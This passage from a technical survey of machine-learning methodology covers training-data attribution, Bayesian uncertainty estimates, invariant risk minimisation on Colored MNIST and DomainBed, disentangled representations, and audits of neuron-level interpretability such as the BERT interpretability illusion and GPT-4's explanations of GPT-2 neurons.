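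The influences are also small, which makes them even harder to check directly. An influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage in the training data would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare, and no passage reached 1 in the eight cases examined in detail. Each answer therefore depended on a great many passages, and removing any one would have almost no measurable effect in a retraining experiment. Basu and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty on ImageNet.

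Later tests of influence functions have given mixed results. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) tried them on several tasks and concluded that they "consistently perform poorly in most settings". In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them by retraining models with controlled data, which earlier work on language-model pretraining had not done. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and tested three Hessian approximations on questions about grammar and facts. The examples ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property in question, and the share and kind of relevant examples varied between the two settings. These results are better than chance but not reliable enough to attribute a particular answer to a particular document.

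Researchers also disagree about whether influence functions outperform methods that need less compute. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for methods that trace outputs to training data, includes BM25, a keyword search formula that does not use the model's internals. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25 beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found little agreement between methods based on gradients, on activations and on similarity of wording. Agreement was consistently low across models but varied with the task. If the rankings differ this much, at most one kind of method can be ranking the whole training set correctly, and similar scores on a practical task are not enough to identify it.

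Larger networks broke the assumption behind the influence function formula, and larger training sets made the effect of any one example too small to check. Faster approximations have solved the computational problem, but estimating the effect of retraining remains unsolved for large networks.

### Uncertainty estimates

An ordinary network has one fixed set of parameters, so nothing in its output reflects how uncertain those parameters are. Bayesian neural networks address this by learning a probability distribution q(θ) over the parameters, usually a mean and a variance for each one. Computing the correct distribution exactly is infeasible. Stochastic variational inference (SVI) instead adjusts q to maximise

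E[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term rewards parameters drawn from q that fit the training data D. The second penalises q for moving away from a distribution p chosen in advance. To classify an image, the network draws several sets of parameters from q and averages the answers they give. If those answers differ, the network's confidence falls.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared SVI with several alternatives on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, and text and advertising data. It measured calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and how quickly calibration worsened as the test images were corrupted more severely. SVI was very promising on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but difficult to get working at all on ImageNet, where the paper reported results only for a version that applies SVI to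 just the last layer.

The study does not isolate the cause. ImageNet has larger images and more classes than CIFAR-10, and the researchers also used a deeper network for it, a ResNet-50 instead of a ResNet-20. They had similar trouble with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), an older design for text, on a dataset of newsgroup messages much smaller than CIFAR-10, so the type of network must matter as well as the amount of data.

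Epifano and colleagues found a related limit when they used a Bayesian network trained by a variational method to improve influence estimates. It gave better estimates on Iris than any ordinary network they tried, but the advantage disappeared on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those experiments measured the accuracy of influence functions, not calibration.

Deep ensembles, a much simpler method, kept working on larger datasets. A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions. In the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles did best on most measures, including on ImageNet, and about five networks were often enough. They need several times the computation but no new objective or special architecture. All the methods, including ensembles, became less well calibrated as the corruption grew worse.

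Other researchers have since made variational training work on large networks, mostly by changing how it searches for q. Osawa and colleagues, in *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), used an optimiser adapted to distributions, along with standard techniques such as data augmentation, and reached accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of Adam, a standard optimiser. Shen, Daheim and colleagues, in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), trained ImageNet classifiers and GPT-2 from scratch with a variational optimiser called IVON. They report that it matched or beat Adam with nearly the same amount of computation and gave better uncertainty estimates. Although both results come from the optimisers' developers, they are good evidence that the difficulty in 2019 came from the training procedure used then, and that the variational objective can work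 at that scale.

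## Toy datasets built to contain the structure a method looks for

Some toy datasets contain, by design, the structure that a method is meant to find. Success on such a dataset shows that the method can find the structure when it is there, but not that ordinary data have it. This section covers two methods that researchers validated on such datasets. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a robustness method, trains classifiers to ignore misleading cues. Disentangled representation learning, an interpretability method, tries to give a network one internal variable for each property of its input.

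### The idea behind IRM

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) in this literature, pools all the examples and minimises the average error. The pooled data may contain shortcuts. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the network learns to recognise landscapes and fails on a cow at the beach.

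Their remedy uses the fact that data often come from several sources, which they call environments. Suppose that 80% of cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. The link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and the shape of a cow does not. IRM therefore looks for a representation Φ of the input such that one and the same classifier w, placed on top of Φ, is the best possible classifier in every training environment:

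minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w is optimal for Φ in every environment e

Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. Solving this exactly is impractical, because checking each candidate Φ means finding the best classifier for every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ]

Now Φ is the whole network, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies its output. The derivative measures whether scaling the network's output slightly up or down would reduce the error in environment e. If it would, the network is not optimal there, and the training objective adds a penalty weighted by λ.

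For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, the error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the label, and a predictor that relies on a cue outputs +c or −c. If the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment, the best c there is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If it agrees 80% of the time in a second environment, the best c there is 0.6. A compromise of 0.7 is too small in the first environment, where the derivative is −0.07, and too large in the second, where it is +0.07, so both add to the penalty. If the cue instead agrees 75% of the time in both environments, the best c is 0.5 and the penalty at that value is zero.

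### Building Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, which they made from the handwritten digits in four steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Choose a colour that agrees with the final label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second and 10% in the test environment.
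4. Draw the digit in that colour, red or green.

A network that uses only the shape of the digit can reach at most 75% accuracy in all three environments, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. A classifier that uses only the colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, or 85% on average. In the test environment, the relationship between colour and label is reversed, and the same classifier is right 10% of the time.

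In the pooled training data, colour is right and shape wrong for about 21% of images (0.25 × 0.85), while shape is right and colour wrong for about 11% (0.75 × 0.15). Ordinary training should therefore lead even a network that detects both perfectly to follow the colour whenever they conflict.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
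| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network's training accuracy was slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, which suggests that it had memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM came within about six points of a network given no colour information, although its training did not specify which cue to ignore.

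The result depends on the flipped labels. Without them, shape would predict the label perfectly and colour would not, so a network that reached zero training error would have to use shape. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when some predictor can reach zero error everywhere, ordinary training with enough varied data should find it. They suggest that this is why ERM works so well when people have labelled the pictures by looking at them. ERM has to fail on Colored MNIST, but it may not have to fail on many other image classification tasks.

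The comparison also favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for ERM arbitrarily, but for IRM tried random settings and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the three environments, including the test environment. Nobody can tune a network this way when the test environment is unknown.

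Small changes to the toy dataset could make IRM fail. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020) coloured MNIST digits differently, with two fixed colours per digit in training, and ran the IRM developers' published code. They tried two ways of dividing the data into environments and replaced the original network with a convolutional one. IRM never did better than ordinary training, while a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

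### The benchmark on realistic images

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of the four people who developed IRM, later ran the most influential test of it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for methods that learn from several environments and have to work in a new one. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets, holding out each environment in turn. Every method got 20 random choices of settings for each held-out environment, and they repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

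They also treated the choice of settings as part of the method. One rule picked the settings with the best accuracy on held-back images from the training environments. Another used images from the test environment instead. They considered this second rule invalid for benchmarking but useful for showing the best a method could do. The figures below are average accuracies in the test environments.

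| Dataset | ERM, tuned on training environments | IRM, tuned on training environments | ERM, tuned on test environment | IRM, tuned on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 51.8 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| VLCS (four photo collections) | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.8 | 77.1 |
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 84.6 |
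| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 67.5 | 66.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.6 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 66.0 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

With tuning on the training environments, IRM lost its advantage even on Colored MNIST. A colour classifier scores 85% in those environments and a shape classifier at most 75%, so selecting for accuracy there always favours colour. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed tuning on the test environment, IRM beat ERM on Colored MNIST by almost 12 points, which accounted for its whole lead in the average. Over the five realistic datasets, IRM was on average about 1.3 points behind ERM with tuning on the training environments and about 2.1 points behind with tuning on the test environment.

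None of the other methods did much better. CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's features match across environments, had the best average with tuning on the training environments, at 67.2. ERM also beat the best results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in earlier papers on four datasets, including PACS (85.7 to 84.5). They attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of the usual ResNet-18), varied distortions of the training images and careful tuning. They add that the same techniques might also improve the competing methods. Part of the apparent progress therefore probably came from comparison with a weak baseline, as with the successors to class activation mapping.

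Later comparisons on the same five realistic datasets gave similar results. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists averages of 63.3 for ERM and 61.6 for IRM, with the largest gap again on DomainNet. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers the possible explanation that adding a penalty makes a network fit even its training data worse, and that this harm outweighs the penalty's benefit.

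The benchmark does not fully settle whether IRM works on large images, because the realistic datasets differ from Colored MNIST in more than size. In Colored MNIST, the environment changes how a cue relates to the label, which is the kind of change IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in the other datasets the environment mostly changes what the pictures look like, so a network trained on photographs and paintings has to recognise sketches. IRM's poor results on DomainNet do show that using it without knowing which kind of change to expect can do harm.

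### Why the penalty can fail

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit's shape and one for its colour. This version has no images to process and assumes unlimited data, so any failure must come from the objective itself. With the original probabilities, the penalty selects the predictor that uses only shape, as intended.

They then changed the probabilities so that 10% of labels disagree with the shape, while the colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Shape is now the stronger cue. They compared the exact form of IRM with the practical one, in which the penalty must be zero, and recorded the squared-error loss of each:

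| Environment | ERM | Exact IRM | Practical IRM | Always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Training, colour wrong 25% of the time | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

Practical IRM relied on colour more than ordinary training did and performed worse in the test environment. The penalty failed because it measures only whether making all the answers stronger or weaker together would help. The learned predictor outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour agree, which is slightly too confident, and about 0.29 when they conflict, which is not confident enough. In each training environment, these two errors cancel exactly in the derivative, so the penalty is zero even though the predictor uses colour. This predictor also has a lower training error than the shape predictor,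 so it scores better on the objective.

More data would not have helped, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data. Adding more environments in which the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time would not have helped either, because the method would still pick the same predictor. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on Colored MNIST images with these probabilities, IRM and ERM did about equally well in the test environment. The original probabilities happened to avoid this failure, which has nothing to do with scale because it already occurs in a problem with four possible inputs.

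In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied when the method fails, using a model in which each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label is fixed, with environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between environments. If the mixture is linear, the exact IRM objective finds the right predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, the best solution uses some environmental features, and a solution that uses only environmental features can even have a lower training error than the right predictor.

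Colored MNIST meets this condition because it has two training environments and one environmental feature, colour. However, its two-valued cues fit the model only loosely. Photographs vary in many features, such as background, lighting, season and camera, and the datasets in DomainBed have between three and six environments.

For non-linear mixtures, which are closer to real photographs, their result is more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on nearly all the training data and falls back on the solution from ordinary training (ERM) everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny, so the objective barely distinguishes it from the right predictor. But in a test environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. If the environmental cues are reversed there, as the colours are in Colored MNIST, its accuracy is close to zero.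 The proof shows that such a predictor exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training finds it, and the experiments on Colored MNIST suggest that training sometimes finds a better one.

### When invariance should help

Defenders of the approach reply that these results show the limits of one objective, and that looking for invariance can still be right under specific conditions. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove a result of this kind that also covers non-linear data. Suppose a feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, and each environment has a modified version, also among the possible environments, in which the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Then a predictor based on that feature has the smallest possible worst-case error.

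Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. Someone could photograph the same dog in a studio, with the same wind and light but in front of a green screen, so that the background gave no information about the animal. If the classifier might be given such pictures, relying on the animal alone is the best policy. If it will only be given pictures of animals in their natural habitats, the background is useful and ignoring it lowers accuracy. The example clarifies when an invariant predictor is desirable, but not whether IRM's penalty will find one.

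Other defenders changed the penalty. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) accept that none of the earlier methods did significantly better than ERM under DomainBed's rules. Their method penalises differences between environments in how much the gradients of individual examples vary within each one. They report that it beat ERM on all five realistic datasets. They also tested it on Colored MNIST, so the tests covered both kinds of change. The result comes from the method's developers, and gains on this benchmark are usually a point or two.

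Colored MNIST has remained a difficult test. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that in the environment with reversed colours, ERM scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5% and twelve other established methods between 20.3% and 27.6%. The paper's own method scored 59.9%. IRM had become known for its results on this dataset, but when its users could no longer choose the settings that suited it, it scored about the same as ERM, the method it was meant to replace.

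In 2025, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular datasets cannot show the benefit of ignoring unstable cues. On these datasets, networks that do better on familiar data also do better on unfamiliar data, which would not happen if the shortcuts were seriously misleading there. If the argument is right, ERM does well on DomainBed partly because of the datasets. A fair test of IRM would need realistic images in which the cues reverse, and such images are harder to collect than Colored MNIST was to make.

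### Disentangled representations

Many image models compress a picture into a short list of numbers, called latent variables, from which they can rebuild it. Normally each latent variable mixes several properties of the picture. A disentangled representation has one latent variable for each property that changes independently in the data (a factor of variation), such as an object's size or position. A person could then read the size from one number, or change that number to resize the object without moving it.

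The usual tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks. An encoder turns the picture x into a probability distribution q(z | x) over the latent variables z, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from z. In 2017 Higgins and colleagues proposed the β-VAE, which maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises q for differing from a fixed distribution p(z), in which all the latent variables are independent. Setting β above 1 strengthens this penalty, in the hope that independent latent variables will correspond to the independent factors.

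Researchers tested disentanglement, the idea that each latent variable should follow a single factor of variation, mainly on artificial pictures. A standard dataset, dSprites, contains 737,280 pictures of white shapes on a black background. They show every combination of 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions exactly once, so the factors are few, known and independent. Researchers can therefore score a representation by checking whether each latent variable follows only one factor. They can't do this with ordinary photographs, because nobody has a list of the true factors.

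### The impossibility theorem and the large experiment

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence is not enough to disentangle latent variables when there are no labels and no assumptions about the model or the data. Any set of two or more independent latent variables can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one, while the new variables have exactly the same distribution as the old.

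Take two independent factors z₁ and z₂, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new variables are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. If z₁ is an object's size and z₂ its position, then u₁ and u₂ each mix size and position. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same pictures from u as the original decoder produced from z. Both models therefore fit the pictures equally well, and you can't tell from the pictures which model has the factors a person would name. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* finds this non-identifiability problem across the field, and in this case it can be proved.

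Disentanglement may still be possible in practice despite the theorem, since every real method has built-in preferences. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six leading methods on seven datasets with known factors. The methods did make the latent variables more independent on average, as intended. But the random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and a lucky run of one method could beat an unlucky run of a supposedly better one. They found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels for the true factors. They also did not find that models with better disentanglement scores needed fewer examples to learn a later task, which is one of the main reasons to want such models.

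If the theorem rules out success without built-in preferences, the success on artificial shapes must have come from some preference. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for (Beta-)VAE Based Architectures*, traced it to how much each factor changes the pixels. A VAE tends to align its latent variables with the directions along which the pictures vary most, much as principal components do. In the standard datasets, those directions happen to coincide with the factors. The researchers altered each picture slightly, keeping every factor intact but removing this coincidence, and the leading VAE methods no longer disentangled the factors. The experiment identified a property of the small setting that the methods' success depended on, without testing them in a larger one.

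### From drawn shapes to photographs of objects

Testing on real photographs requires controlling the factors that vary in them. For *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), Gondal, Wüthrich and colleagues used a robotic arm to move objects in front of cameras while varying seven factors, including the object's colour, shape and size and the arm's position. They photographed every combination, more than a million in all, and produced a realistic and a simple computer simulation of the same scenes.

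Models trained on simulated pictures did poorly on real photographs. The choice of method and settings transferred much better, as can also happen with probes, so a researcher could tune on the simulation, where the factors are known, and then train new models on the photographs. But the photographs, like dSprites, had a handful of factors that the experimenters varied independently.

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2021) used a less convenient dataset in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. It contained a million simulated images of a three-fingered robot and a cube, at a higher resolution than earlier datasets, and more than 1,800 annotated photographs of the real robot. The factors were correlated because the fingers and the cube cannot occupy the same space. The usual architectures were too small for this dataset, so they designed larger ones. They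 found that a model's disentanglement score was a good predictor of how well a later task trained on its representation worked in unfamiliar conditions.

This is more encouraging than the 2019 result but compatible with it, because Locatello and colleagues asked whether disentanglement reduces the number of examples needed, while Dittadi and colleagues asked whether it helps when conditions change. The 2021 study shows that the representation can be useful once a model has it. Obtaining it without help is still the problem, and computing the score that predicts success requires knowing the true factors.

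### What the toy data established

Experiments on Colored MNIST showed that ordinary training can prefer a misleading cue, and that a penalty can sometimes remove that preference without anyone identifying the cue. Experiments on the artificial shapes showed that a model can separate factors without being given their labels. Neither dataset could show how often the necessary conditions hold elsewhere, because each was built to meet them. Colored MNIST has two environments that differ only in the strength of one cue, and the shapes have a few independent factors that each change the pixels by a convenient amount.

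For IRM, the idea of invariance is sound when cues really do reverse, but the practical penalty did not always enforce it, and the reported success depended on seeing the test environment. For disentanglement, the objective itself cannot identify the factors, and this was hard to see because the datasets favoured the answer people wanted. More realistic images alone did not expose either flaw, but an example with four possible inputs exposed the one in IRM's penalty, and a two-variable calculation exposed the one in the disentanglement objective.

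Researchers have since focused on supplying the missing information. Some give the model pairs of pictures that differ in only a few factors, and others give it data recorded before and after someone changes one factor. Under suitable assumptions, they can prove that the true factors are recoverable from such data. Much of this work is now called causal representation learning, which also allows the factors to influence one another.

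The proofs have not yet guaranteed success on real data. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built an optical experiment with known inputs that satisfies the main assumptions of these methods. They tried methods from several approaches, and all failed to recover the inputs. Most still failed when the real measurements were replaced with a simpler artificial version, so the step from artificial to real data was not the only difficulty. Some methods also relied on assumptions about how the inputs combine to form an image, which did not hold in the real apparatus.

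## From selected neurons to all neurons

Researchers working on disentanglement tried to train networks in which each internal variable follows one property of the input. Others looked for such variables in networks that had not been trained for this purpose, and found neurons that each seemed to respond to one recognisable thing. The best examples have held up well, but the researchers had picked them out of thousands of neurons. The claim that neurons in general are interpretable became much weaker once people examined every neuron in a network, or the same neurons on different text.

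### The sentiment neuron and the curve detectors

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. The model was an LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units that learned to predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time. When the researchers later trained a linear classifier on these units to detect sentiment, they found that a single unit accounted for most of the classifier's performance.

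They tested this unit on IMDB film reviews. With one threshold on its value, it classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When they fixed the unit at +1, the model wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at −1, the model wrote negative ones, although some of these also contained positive sentences.

This evidence is stronger than that for most later claims about neurons, because the test covered a whole dataset and included an intervention. But it concerns one unit, which the researchers found by looking for whatever best predicted a label they already had. It gives no reason to expect the other 4,095 units to be as easy to interpret. The representation as a whole also worked less well outside product and film reviews. On Yelp business reviews, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of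 labelled examples grew 10,000-fold. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model, trained on product reviews, had not learned about hospitality, location and similar topics.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made a more general claim about image networks. After thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), they believed that the typical neuron was understandable. Their most thorough example was a family of curve detectors in an early layer, each of which responds to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels at one particular angle.

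They supported this label in seven ways. Images optimised to activate the neurons contained curves, and so did the ImageNet photographs that activated them most. Photographs that activated them moderately showed less perfect curves, or curves at slightly the wrong angle. The neurons also responded as expected to artificially drawn curves, and when the researchers rotated a picture, the response passed from one neuron in the family to the next. The incoming weights could be read as a procedure for detecting curves, and later neurons used the output to detect circles and spirals. Finally, when the researchers set the weights by hand, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

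Olah and colleagues also described polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things, which shows that it is not responding to something they have in common. Polysemantic neurons, which the superposition hypothesis tries to explain, make connections hard to interpret. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships between meanings.

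### How a neuron gets its label

Most neurons have had far fewer than seven tests. The usual method is to run the network on a dataset, find the ten or twenty inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and name what they share.

Suppose that a neuron reaches a value of 10 on questions about songs, 6 on sentences that begin with a date and 5 on descriptions of people reaching into their pockets. If the dataset contains a hundred thousand questions and a few dozen are about songs, the top ten will all be about songs. The label "questions about songs" then describes those ten inputs but misses the dates and pockets, which would appear much further down the list, where nobody looks, or not at all if the dataset has no such sentences. The label may also be wrong about the songs, since the neuron might be responding to quotation marks or a sentence structure that the ten questions share.

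### The illusion in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google ran into this problem while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a 2018 language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they ran the unmodified model on 624,712 sentences from four sources. For each sentence they took the final layer's activation at a special token that BERT adds to its input, and treated each of the activation's 768 numbers as a neuron. The label for neuron 221 depended on which source the sentences came from.

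| Source of sentences | Number of sentences | What the sentences with the highest values had in common |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Asking what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, with a date at the start |
| Novels | 198,085 | A character taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The fourth source was a random sample of 203,736 items from Wikipedia. Neuron 221 was not unusual. The researchers showed people sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. Two people judged each set, knowing which source it came from but not how the sentences had been chosen. Some sets came from randomly selected neurons, some came from random directions, where sentences were ranked by a random weighted sum of all 768 numbers, and the rest were ten sentences drawn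 at random.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern | The two people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. A researcher with only the Quora questions would have found a convincing pattern for most neurons and seen no sign that the same neurons showed different patterns in other sources.

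Neurons did no better than the random directions, which served as a null baseline. A readable pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore no evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent the pattern, because an analyst could find a pattern to name for any direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons. First, each source covers only a narrow part of English. A linear classifier could tell from the activations which source a sentence came from, so the top sentences from different sources lie in different regions of activation space. Second, sentences with similar meanings have similar activations. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often close neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic whether or not the direction has anything to do with it. The top sentences resembled each other's nearest neighbours more in the sets that people found meaningful,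 which supports this explanation. Finally, people see patterns too readily. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

The researchers also considered whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from all the others accounted for 48% of the top positions across neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed this 1%, and even when they removed the furthest 10%.

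Some relationships between neurons and words did hold in all four sources. For each neuron, the researchers sorted a source's sentences into five equal groups by the neuron's value and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In each source, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs passed this test, and 1.9% passed it in all four. Chance cannot explain that 1.9%, because only about 1.7% of pairs would pass by chance in even a single source. The words involved were most often common ones such as "can" and "is", along with quotation marks, rather than words for the topics people had named.

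### Scoring an explanation for every neuron

People can study only so many neurons by hand. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages of text. Give GPT-4 the 20 passages on which the neuron reached its highest values, with the value at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
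2. Give GPT-4 only this description and some text, and ask it to predict the neuron's value at each token.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted values and the true ones.

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values, and 0 means that there is no relationship. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe a more demanding score that Bills and colleagues used as a reference. It replaces the neuron's values with the predicted ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how much the model's output changes:

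score = 1 − (average change with the predicted values) / (average change with the neuron's mean value)

The ablation score equals 1 if replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones leaves the model's output unchanged, and 0 if the predictions do no better than a constant. Calculating it takes far more computation than calculating the correlation between predicted and real activations, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable approximation.

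Most neurons respond rarely, so a random sample of text may contain no response to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top and random passages. This test is easier than one on random passages alone, because half the passages are the kind GPT-4 used to write the description.

Even so, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, roughly a third of one percent of the total, had a score of at least 0.8, but many of these neurons were not very interesting. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score on the mixed passages was 0.147 in layer 10, and scores fell further in deeper layers.

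A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find it. GPT-4's failures explain some of the low scores, because human explanations scored better, and GPT-4's own scores rose when it was asked to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions. But Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that GPT-4 could describe, by alternately writing a description and adjusting the direction to fit it. In layer 10 these directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of individual neurons. GPT-4 could evidently describe some directions in that layer, but not most individual neurons. The comparison favours the directions, though, because they were optimised for the score.

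Scores also fell sharply when Bills and colleagues applied the same procedure to larger models. The drop may reflect depth rather than a failure to carry over, because larger models have more layers and OpenAI suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. But scores were already low for most neurons in GPT-2 XL, a small model by 2023 standards, so the procedure was failing before it was applied to larger models.

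### An audit of the best explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the top-ranked neurons were reliably readable. Roughly 1,700 neurons in GPT-2 XL, about 0.6% of the total, scored 0.8 or more, and the paper sampled 300 of them.

For each neuron they built two sets of sentences. One contained words or phrases that fitted the explanation, to test whether the neuron responded to them. The other contained text to which the neuron responded, to test whether the explanation covered it. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of the text to which the neurons responded (recall). Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on a measure that combines precision and recall, so the original explanations did contain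 real information.

A neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence mentioning Wednesday, but not to one about Thursday. It also responded to a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence that didn't mention any day of the week.

Huang and colleagues show how an explanation can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. Suppose that a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring used ten passages, five with the neuron's highest values and five drawn at random. The first five all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. A random passage exposes the mistake only if it happens to contain "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the probability that at least one of the five will is

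1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

and the faulty explanation escapes detection 99.5% of the time. In the audit, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with the new measure, so among the best-scored neurons a higher score did not indicate a better explanation.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons play the causal role that their explanations imply. GPT-2 XL can complete a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron labelled "years" represents the year, then copying its value from a run on a different year should change the answer accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons played this role.

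*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, 2025) applied two simple checks to the common measures for scoring neuron explanations and found that many gave the same score after massive changes to the labels they were supposed to evaluate. Similar automatic scores for SAE directions also failed to separate trained language models from randomised ones.

### Readability and size in vision networks

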